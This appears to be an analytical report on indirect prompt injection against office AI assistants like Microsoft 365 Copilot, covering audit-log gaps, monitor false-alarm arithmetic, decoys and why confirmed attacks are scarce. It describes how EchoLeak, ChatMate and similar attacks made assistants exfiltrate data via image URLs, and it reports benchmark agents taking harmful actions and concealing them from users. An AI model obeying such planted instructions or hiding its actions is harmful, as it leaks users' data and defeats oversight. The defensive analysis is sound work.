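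The manager would then suspect the saleswoman, or someone who had stolen her password. This is a sensible place to start, because companies have dealt with dishonest employees and stolen passwords for decades, but it is a mistake that the Copilot record does little to correct. Microsoft states that audit details for Copilot do not include the identity of the device, so the record alone can't show whether the question came from her laptop or a stranger's. Sign-in logs would help, because they would show every sign-in coming from her usual laptop and network. Salesloft Drift's customers, by contrast, could spot their intruder because he connected from rented servers and through Tor.

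If the manager only resets the password and closes the case, the stranger's email stays in the inbox and may trigger the attack again the next time someone asks the assistant about enquiries. An investigator who finds a hostile email can also be wrong to rule out a stolen password, because the assistant may never have read the email. The evidence in the Cline case has a similar gap, since no published log connects the hostile bug report to the misused token.

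### What Microsoft's products record

According to Microsoft's guide to the audit log, records of Copilot interactions include the user, the time and the application. They also list the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed, with an identifier for each and the kind of access, such as reading or modifying, as well as the plug-ins and agents involved. With these records, the pump firm could match the stranger's email to Friday's question and see that Copilot had also read the quotations.

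Microsoft keeps the audit logs for 180 days by default, though this depends on the organisation's licence and settings. If the customer had mentioned the rival's offer eight months after the theft, the record might already have been deleted.

According to the playbook quoted by TechInformed, "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text". *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025) lists the same limitation among the "known gaps" of the table that security teams search for suspicious activity. Investigators have to get the text from Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools. Copilot also leaves a record of each exchange in the user's mailbox. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found that Microsoft had encoded part of that record, but that anyone with access could easily decode it.

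Two fields in the audit log flag possible attacks. "JailbreakDetected" marks a prompt in which the user seems to be trying to bypass Copilot's safeguards. "XPIADetected", named after the cross-prompt injection attack, marks a file or other item that seems to contain planted instructions. When Microsoft announced that security teams could search for these flags, it wrote that Copilot blocks or ignores hostile instructions once it detects them, so an item with the XPIA flag is most likely evidence of a failed attempt. EchoLeak worked because Microsoft's filter did not recognise the email as an attack, so a record of a successful theft would probably have carried no flag.

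The flags also need checking before anyone counts them as attempts. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook describes a positive jailbreak flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack.

The ready-made alerts that Microsoft announced with the flags cover injection attempts linked to a risky user, internet address or session. The announcement mentions planted instructions only in SharePoint files. The saleswoman has a clean record and a normal session, and the hostile text came by email, so the firm might get no alert even if the filter had recognised the text.

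Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a July notice to customers, describes a new feature that checks incoming email for instructions aimed at AI assistants, classes such messages as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that this happens before the email reaches a mailbox where an assistant could read it. Microsoft (2026) later moved the general release from early September to early October. The feature labels each detection "Prompt Injection Protection", so customers can count attempts that were previously hard to separate from other phishing. That count leaves out any attempts the feature fails to recognise, and only customers with certain premium licences get the feature.

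Licences also limit who can carry out a full investigation. Microsoft's playbook relies on four of its security products, according to TechInformed, and a medium-sized manufacturer may not have bought them all. Even a customer with all four may be unable to trace the whole attack, because none of the common audit fields that Microsoft lists covers requests that Teams or Bing makes to an outside server after the answer appears. The customer would have to ask Microsoft about them.

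### When the log was incomplete

In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could read a file without leaving the expected entry in the audit log. When he asked Copilot to summarise a document and not include a link to it, Copilot produced the summary, but the log did not list the file. Korman discovered this by accident while trying to produce log entries for a product test, so he concluded that customers could also trigger it by accident.

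Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which told him on 2 August that it would release a full fix on 17 August. Office 365 IT Pros tried the same trick a few days after 17 August, and the log listed the files correctly. By Korman's account, Microsoft rated the flaw "important", declined to give it a CVE number and said it had no plans to tell customers. He objected that companies use these logs in investigations and lawsuits and needed to know that theirs might be wrong. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury of Zenity had pointed out the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix.

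The gap may make it harder to tell whether anyone used EchoLeak. The email in that attack contained an instruction that Copilot never mention the email as a source, which resembles Korman's request to leave out the link. Before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, that instruction might also have kept the email out of the customer's audit log. This is a guess, because Korman tested files, not emails, and Microsoft may have internal records that the gap did not affect. But a customer who searched its own log for that period and found nothing has only weak evidence that it was not attacked.

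Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes another gap, in the Microsoft product that companies use to build their own agents. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found in August 2025 that four kinds of administrative change left no entry in the log, including removing an agent's login requirement and switching off the recording of its conversations. An attacker who had gained the right to edit an agent could have opened it to the public, turned off its records and questioned it from outside. Copilot's usual interaction record would not have captured the questioning, because Microsoft creates one only for logged-in users.

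Microsoft fixed the logging by October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four changes appeared in the logs. In November, two were missing again. Microsoft worked on another fix, but Datadog still saw inconsistent results. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even with complete logs, an automatic monitor has to find a few hostile interactions among an enormous number of harmless ones. Suppose that one interaction in a million is hostile, and that the monitor detects 90 percent of the hostile ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. These rates are invented for illustration, because Microsoft's announcement of its flags gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

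Ten million interactions would then include 10 hostile ones, of which the monitor would detect 9. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 9 of roughly 10,009 alerts would be real, or about one in 1,100. In general, if *h* is the hostile share of interactions, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

share of alerts that are real = *h* × *d* / (*h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

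A company whose 500 employees each ask the assistant 20 questions a day has 10,000 interactions a day. Its monitor would raise about ten false alarms every working day. A hostile interaction would occur once every 100 working days, and the monitor would have a one in ten chance of missing it. At 15 minutes per alert, an analyst would spend two and a half hours a day on false alarms. After a few months, the analyst might well close a real alert as quickly as the false ones.

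Reducing a monitor's false alarms helps far more than improving its detection of attacks. Even if the monitor caught every attack, only about one alert in 1,000 would be real. If it instead misjudged one harmless interaction in 100,000, rather than one in 1,000, about one alert in 12 would be real.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common attacks are, which nobody has measured for office assistants. The GitHub study of hidden text found about one attack for every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. At that rate, about one in 3,700 alerts from the same monitor would be correct. The rate might be higher for an assistant that reads a public sales inbox, and almost zero for one that reads only internal files.

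A second check, such as looking for an outside web address in the assistant's answer, can improve these odds considerably. Suppose such an address appears in every real theft and in one false alarm in a thousand. Of the 10,009 alerts, the 9 real ones and about 10 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. A supplier's newsletter full of commands ("click here", "forward this to your team") and linked images could trigger both.

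### Evidence that would strengthen a case

The pump firm could plant a decoy, such as a quotation for an invented customer with a contact address that it has used nowhere else. If a stranger writes to that address, somebody outside has read the quotation. CrowdStrike's decoy credentials on GitHub worked on the same principle. The stranger's message wouldn't show how the quotation left the firm, because a thief with the saleswoman's password could also have copied it. But employees have no reason to open the decoy, so its access history should be very short. If the only entry is the assistant's search on that Friday, the firm knows which interaction to examine.

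A mail provider or assistant vendor may find the stranger's paragraph in the inboxes of five other manufacturers. On its own, this shows only that somebody made several attempts. If all the firms lost data soon after their assistants read the email, the evidence for an attack through the assistants is much stronger, because separate password thefts would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Investigators can replay the incident by putting the email in a test mailbox with made-up quotations, giving the assistant the same permissions and asking the saleswoman's question again. They should do this many times with the hidden paragraph and equally often without it. If the assistant writes prices into an image address in 14 of 20 trials with the paragraph and in none without it, that shows the paragraph can cause the act, but not that it did so on the Friday in question. A failed replay is even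 harder to interpret, because the vendor may have changed the model or its filters in the meantime. Embrace The Red's researcher had this problem when consumer Copilot began to block a document that had worked before. The vendor is better placed to run the test if it can restore the version that was in use that day.

Varonis's description of SearchLeak shows the log entry that the theft leaves on the attacker's server, a request for an image with the stolen email title in its URL. If police seized the stranger's server, they might find a similar entry containing the pump firm's prices. The request would have come from the vendor's service, so its IP address would not identify the victim, but the prices would. An attacker can forge a log, so investigators would need to compare the entry with the vendor's records. If the entry had the same URL as the one in the saleswoman's answer, and was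 logged in the same second, it would be very hard to attribute the theft to a stolen password.

The server log is probably the strongest of these four kinds of evidence, because it shows both the route and the loss, but it is also the one a victim is least likely to get. Decoys are cheap, and a company can set them up before anything goes wrong.

### Testing the monitoring with planted attacks

A company can stage an attack to find out whether it would notice a real one. At the pump firm, a tester could email the shared inbox a message with a hidden paragraph containing instructions for the assistant to put an invented quotation into an image address at a domain the firm controls. The tester would then wait for an employee to ask the assistant about enquiries and record what happened at each stage. The mail filter might stop the message, the assistant might ignore the instructions, or the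 data might reach the domain without anyone raising an alarm. The analysts shouldn't know the date, or they will look harder than usual.

Unlike someone investigating a real incident, a tester who plants an attack has a complete list of what should appear in the records. If data reached the test domain but the retrieval record doesn't list the planted email, the log has a gap. If the log is complete but nobody got an alert, the detection rules need work. If an analyst got the alert and dismissed it, the firm may have too many false alarms.

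A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the monitoring catches 18 of 20 planted attacks, the measured rate is 90 percent, but the true rate for attacks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because a company has plenty of harmless interactions. Analysts can review a few weeks of alerts and divide the number of false ones by the number of interactions in that period.

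The choice of test attacks matters more than their number. A monitor that catches every test attack containing a well-known phrase may still miss an email worded like EchoLeak's. Gavish describes how Google handles this in Gemini for Workspace. Google reproduces each newly discovered attack, generates variants of it, and leaves some variants out of its filters' training data so that it can test the filters on unfamiliar examples. It then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without a given defence to measure that defence's effect. These tests measure whether Google's defences stop an attack, so a customer would still have to test whether its own staff would notice one that got through.

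Tests of the log itself can be much simpler, with no need for hostile text. Datadog made a series of changes to an agent, waited 24 hours for the entries to arrive and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events. Such tests need repeating because vendors change hosted products without the customer doing anything. A company that ran Datadog's test only in October 2025 would have seen all four changes in the log and had no reason to suspect that two would be missing in November.

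## What does the scarcity of confirmed cases imply?

By December 2026, no victim, vendor or incident responder had publicly confirmed a theft of company data through instructions planted for an office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. For business agents more broadly, first-hand sources have confirmed exploitation in the Nx attack and the Instagram account thefts, but neither is a clear example of prompt injection. The lack of confirmed thefts through office assistants has at least five possible explanations: criminals may prefer easier methods, their attempts may fail, vendors may fix flaws before criminals exploit them, attacks may succeed unnoticed, or people who know of attacks may not disclose them.

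Several of these explanations can be true together, because each accounts for cases lost at a different stage. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts in a year, 1 percent succeed, victims notice 5 percent of the successes, and a fifth of those victims go public. The public would then hear of one case out of 100 thefts. It would also hear of one case if criminals made only ten attempts, five succeeded, victims noticed two, and one victim went public.

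### Cheaper ways in

Google said the past lack of attacks was because attackers regarded indirect prompt injection as "exotic and difficult" and because even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Evoke Security's *You Don't Need Prompt Injection to Compromise Agentic Systems* similarly predicts that attackers will change their existing methods as little as possible. The best evidence for this view is that the intruders who took data from Salesloft Drift's customers and from Vercel used stolen tokens, so they didn't need an agent to obey them.

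But trying a prompt injection takes very little effort. A hostile email is no harder to send than other spam, and the bug report filed with Cline needed only a one-sentence title. The GitHub search found 24 attacks addressed to a project's own agent, so some people already consider the effort worthwhile.

This explanation would gain the most support if mail providers checked a large sample of inboxes for hidden text and found almost no instructions for assistants, even at companies whose assistants had obeyed such instructions in tests. That would suggest there were few attempts for models to resist or victims to hide.

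### Attempts that fail

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. About 3 percent of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which an outsider attacking a company could not.

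The defence did even better in an informal test reported by Willison. Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a secret, and none of about 6,000 attempts worked. The agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions not to obey emails.

An attack can also fail before the model reads it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) examined attempts to influence AI search engines through planted text. Earlier experiments had given the doctored document directly to the model. When the document had to compete in a realistic search first, most kinds of attack never reached the model that writes the answer. Only those that another language model had helped to optimise still worked. Similarly, for an attack to work on an office assistant, the assistant has to find an attacker's email among thousands of others, although Aim Labs designed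 the EchoLeak email with that problem in mind.

Models resisted attacks much less in other tests. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of 19 models, found that attacks succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs on average, as judged by a language model. The rate was 26.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6 percent for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4 percent for the small GPT-5-Nano, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. A low average offers limited comfort, because a criminal would find one attack that works and reuse it rather than send out 271,000 random attempts. In the competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant models worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time.

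Defenders may also be testing against attackers who adapt too little. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected over 600,000 attacks. Drawing on that experience, he reports in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that filters and other defences performed well against fixed lists of hostile prompts but failed when people or programs adapted their attacks to the defence.

If confirmed cases are scarce mainly because attacks fail, inboxes should contain many hostile instructions, and retrieval records should show that assistants read them and carried on with their work. The retrieval records are essential because an email that the assistant never retrieved provides no evidence about the model's resistance.

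### Flaws that vendors fix first

Researchers have reported many flaws in office assistants before any known abuse, and the vendor of a hosted product can fix a flaw for every customer at once. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a recent example, in which a hostile document could open a live channel between an attacker and a user's Copilot session. The attacker could send questions, read the answers and decide what to ask next.

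Lahav's employer, the data security company Rubrik, reported the underlying flaw to Microsoft in February 2026. Microsoft finished fixing it on its servers in April and paid a $48,000 reward, according to HeadTopics' Japanese news item *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. Lahav presented the attack publicly in August. Such rewards probably help, because they let finders earn money legally, without having to look for victims or sell stolen data.

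This explanation covers only the flaws vendors know about and the routes they have closed. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, writes that individual attacks are easy to prevent once they are known, but that nobody can block them as a class. Willison gives an example from July 2026, in which Håkon Måløy made hidden instructions spread through Copilot for Word. When a user wrote a new document using an infected one as a source, Copilot could copy the instructions into the new document, which could then spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, and Willison found no protection that covered the whole class of attack.

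Even a vendor that knows about a vulnerability may leave it open for a while. Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer by having it follow a series of links that spelled them out one letter at a time. Willison reports that Anthropic paid no reward because it said it had already found the problem itself, but Paul's attack had worked.

The timing of hostile traffic could test this explanation. If copies of the EchoLeak email began to arrive only after Aim Labs published its work on 11 June 2025, criminals were too late to exploit the flaw. If a vendor's records showed similar emails months before the researchers' report, the fix did not prevent the first attacks.

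### Thefts that nobody notices

Researchers have shown that a theft through an assistant can be almost invisible to the victim. In the ChatMate demonstration, the user saw only a harmless answer about the uploaded document while the attacker, at another screen, asked Copilot to write out every document containing passwords. Company monitoring may not help much, because the traces are spread across several organisations and even a good monitor can produce so many false alerts that a real one goes unnoticed. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a research review, acknowledges that published attacks may be a biased sample, since sophisticated attackers may never reveal their successes.

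However, thieves often leave evidence when they use what they stole. An extortionist has to contact the victim, a seller has to advertise the data, and using a stolen password leaves a login record. The Instagram thieves even posted their method on Telegram. Undetected theft therefore better explains the scarcity of confirmed attacks by spies and commercial rivals than by ordinary criminals, though a victim who discovers the loss may still blame a stolen password instead of the AI assistant.

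The lack of reports is also consistent with any number of unseen thefts, from none to thousands, so it is not evidence that they happened. That evidence would have to come from a source other than the victims. For example, police might seize an attacker's server and find prices or emails from companies that had reported nothing.

### Cases that victims or vendors keep quiet

The best evidence that companies conceal attacks comes from IBM's 2025 study, in which about 13 organisations told interviewers in confidence that prompt injection had played a part in a breach. No publicly reported victims clearly match them. Companies also have little reason to disclose such breaches voluntarily, and breach laws may not require them to if no personal data was lost.

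Still, the interviewees may have used the term loosely, and even when a company keeps an attack secret, outside incident responders, lawyers and insurers usually learn of it. Some of them publish combined figures without naming clients, and undisclosed attacks should show up in those figures. The reports from BakerHostetler, Verizon and CrowdStrike contain no sign of a large number of them.

A vendor that finds an attack in its own records can keep quiet more easily than a victim that has called in outside help. Showing that this happens would require an internal document, perhaps released in a lawsuit, describing an attack the vendor knew about and did not disclose. A confidential count from insurers that was far higher than the public record would suggest that victims also keep attacks quiet.

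Confirmed attacks by criminals who want money quickly are probably scarce mainly because these criminals have easier methods and the attacks are unreliable. These explanations fit the stolen tokens, the crude text on web pages and the low success rates in the competition, and they don't assume that many people are keeping a secret. They are weaker for espionage, where attackers are more patient and don't need to sell anything.

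### What the silence is worth in numbers

How much anyone can infer from hearing nothing depends on how likely a real attack would be to become public. If *n* attacks occurred and each had an independent chance *p* of becoming public, then:

chance of hearing of none = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 100 attacks has a 1 percent chance of producing a confirmed case, the probability of seeing no confirmed cases is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, that probability falls to about 0.6 percent.

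| Attacks that occurred | Chance of hearing of none if 1% become public | If 5% become public | If 20% become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | Below 0.1% |
| 300 | 5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

The same formula can compare a world with two attacks to a world with 100. If 1 percent of attacks become public, the chance that none do is 98 percent with two attacks and 37 percent with 100. The absence of public cases then favours the two-attack world by less than 3 to 1, which should hardly change the mind of anyone who had good reasons to expect many attacks. If 5 percent become public, it favours the two-attack world by about 150 to 1. Nobody has measured *p*, the share of attacks that become public, so people who agree on every fact in the public record can reasonably disagree about the number of attacks.

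The 37 percent chance of hearing nothing also assumes that each of the 100 attacks is disclosed independently. If one group carried out all of them through a single flaw, the vendor might disclose the whole campaign or none of it. With a 1 percent chance of disclosure, the chance of hearing nothing would then be 99 percent. A few large campaigns are therefore easier to miss than many unrelated attacks, unless each extra victim adds another chance of discovery.

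A second calculation starts from investigated breaches. Suppose investigators examined 22,000 breaches, roughly as many as in Verizon's 2026 data, and attributed none to an assistant. This is hypothetical, because Verizon has published no such result. If a pool like this would contain three recognisable cases on average, the chance of finding none would be about 5 percent, so three is the 95 percent upper bound if investigators would recognise every case. If they would recognise only one in a hundred, those three would represent about 300 actual cases, which raises the bound to 1.4 percent of the breaches.

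Both figures are upper limits on the number of breaches through assistants, and the true number could be zero under either assumption. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, that investigators are equally likely to recognise each one, and that they would report what they found. It does not cover thefts that no company noticed, because those never reach an investigator.

The same rule applies to tests in which every attack fails, such as Irarrázaval's challenge. If the attempts were independent and criminals were no more skilled than the volunteers, dividing 3 by the 6,000 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.05 percent on the success rate. That rate would still allow up to 50 successes from 100,000 hostile emails.

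Anthropic commissioned a more formal test of Claude Code in July 2026. Willison reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Anthropic models with the product's "auto mode", which screens an agent's actions, turned on. The attacks came from 72 scenarios, and repeated attempts at one scenario probably tend to end the same way. The upper bound on the success rate is about 4 percent if only the scenarios count as independent, and about 0.4 percent if all 720 attacks do.

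### Google and the NCSC expect more attacks

Google thinks the conditions that held attackers back "could change soon". It argues that more capable AI systems make better targets, and that attackers who automate their work with agents can attack more cheaply. In April 2026, it therefore expected attempts to soon grow in number and sophistication.

The argument about benefits is convincing, since an assistant that can send money or change records is worth more to a thief than one that only writes summaries. The argument about costs ignores that defenders are also improving. Google based its expectation partly on the rise its own web scan found, but the GitHub search found no growth in attacks between June and September 2026. Neither the scan nor the search covers email, where attacks on office assistants seem most likely.

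The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already issued a warning in December 2025 that relied less on what attackers were doing. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges. He thinks developers may never fully remove the weakness.

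David C therefore advises companies to limit what an attack could achieve. For instance, an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the company would give that stranger. SQL injection caused a wave of breaches, and he warns that "a similar wave of breaches may follow" if companies build AI into most applications without such precautions. He does not claim that this new wave has begun.

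He also expects attackers to need practice, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack early. The account that targeted Cline practiced by opening and closing several test reports over a few days. If attacks on office assistants also take practice, a successful campaign should usually leave a record of failed attempts, at least in the vendor's logs.

### The argument from false confidence

Johann Rehberger, who demonstrated the font attack on Copilot, thinks a period without known attacks can itself create danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red, takes its central idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, data showed that parts eroded in colder temperatures, but people explained the problem away because earlier flights had succeeded. Rehberger sees the same drift in companies that let AI systems act on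 untrusted text and remove human checks because nothing went wrong last time. He writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

Willison (2025) endorsed the essay and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm. A month later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. The worst version he could imagine was a worm that spread through the software packages its victims published. He also admitted that he had made a similar prediction every six months and that it had not yet come true.

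Willison has since become somewhat more hopeful. In June 2026 he wrote that the laboratories' training seemed to make these attacks much harder. In August, six months after the unauthorised Cline release, he still hoped the year would prove his prediction of a disaster wrong, so he evidently did not count Cline as that disaster. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Later that month he described an attack by Rehberger that reportedly got past auto mode 80 percent of the time. The attack made Claude run a hidden malicious file without giving it hostile instructions, so it shows a weakness in the agent's protection but is not a clear case of prompt injection.

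Rehberger's argument is a strong warning about how companies make decisions. A year without a known attack is a poor reason to give an assistant more power, especially if the company couldn't have detected one. But the argument would be equally valid if no criminal had ever tried, so it can't show how common attacks are. The Challenger comparison is also imperfect, because earlier shuttle flights had produced physical signs of damage. Coding agents have something comparable in the Nx attack, where assistants in real use followed the instructions in the attackers' script. For office assistants, the known signs are mostly researchers' demonstrations.

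Willison's failed predictions are evidence against the view that a disaster was always imminent. They are weaker evidence about the coming year, because both the agents and their uses have changed.

### The case that the threat is oversold

Sceptics can point to plenty of exaggeration. For example, the headline of Okemwa (2026), *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, describes the researchers who found SearchLeak as attackers.

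Schulhoff mainly criticizes companies that sell AI filters and automated attack tests. He writes that hostile prompts are no concern "in 99% of cases", because a chatbot without tools can do little harm, a search assistant should reveal only what its user is allowed to see, and a company can confine a coding agent to an isolated environment. The 99 percent is a figure of speech, not a measurement. Schulhoff himself sells training and testing, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

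Schulhoff makes an exception for assistants that read and send email, and describes an attack very like the one on the pump manufacturer. But EchoLeak doesn't fit his view of search assistants, because it worked even though Copilot had only its intended permissions. He also attributes the lack of serious damage partly to the small number of agents in use and their limited abilities. He expects people to lose money and data as agents become more common and capable, so he shares much of the NCSC's concern even though he rejects many of the products on sale.

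chasepd makes a more thorough sceptical case in *Prompt injection is overrated*, a personal blog post that argues most harmful cases are really ordinary access-control mistakes. In one example, a car dealer's agent agrees to sell a car for $1. chasepd asks why the dealer's ordering system accepted that price, since a customer could have sent the same order without the AI. The argument fits Meta's account of the Instagram thefts very well, because the recovery system failed to check the email address, but it fits EchoLeak badly, because the stranger could not have reached the documents without Copilot.

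The blogger accepts that prompt injection matters for coding agents and AI browsers, which can do a lot without the user seeing it, and recommends that users approve every tool the model runs. Such approval may protect them less than it seems. In a study that Anthropic published and Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones, and only 13.6 percent refused it.

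*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, offers an academic argument for worrying less about the model itself. It suggests that other design choices may avoid the risk without the expense and loss of accuracy that come with making a model resistant to attack. The paper is about machine learning in general. Applied to assistants, its argument is close to David C's advice to restrict what the system can do, although Raff, Benaroch and Farris think people worry too much and David C thinks they worry too little. The practical disagreement is about whether companies will restrict their assistants, since Zenity found that vendors often relax hard limits to keep their products useful.

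### SQL injection as a precedent

David C's history of SQL injection suggests that criminals can take years to adopt a published technique. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but by his account attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches then led to safer tools, and he says the flaw is now rare in websites. He describes the technique as nearly 30 years old in 2025, so the peak came at least 12 years after the first description. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. If prompt injection followed the same delay, attacks would peak in about 2034, and we could conclude very little from four fairly quiet years.

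The comparison has several problems. David C dates the peak, not the first criminal use, so his history can't show how long criminals took to start. Criminals may also copy methods much faster now. The hostile report filed with Cline came only weeks after Adnan Khan's similar tests became visible, though its author may not have been a criminal.

Companies are also adopting AI assistants faster than they once built database-driven websites, which could shorten the delay. Two other differences could lengthen it. Microsoft can repair Copilot for everyone, while each website owner had to repair their own site. A hostile email may also work one day and fail the next, whereas an attacker could expect a working SQL command to do the same thing every time. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most.

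Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's text separate from the database's commands, but David C emphasises that language models have no equivalent. If a wave of attacks on language models did come, better tools might not end it the way they can end SQL injection.

The choice of precedent introduces bias. People remember SQL injection because criminals used it so widely, while techniques used only in research rarely serve as warnings. Schulhoff gives the example of researchers who showed that tape on a stop sign could make a self-driving car's vision system misread it, but he knows of no real attack of that kind.
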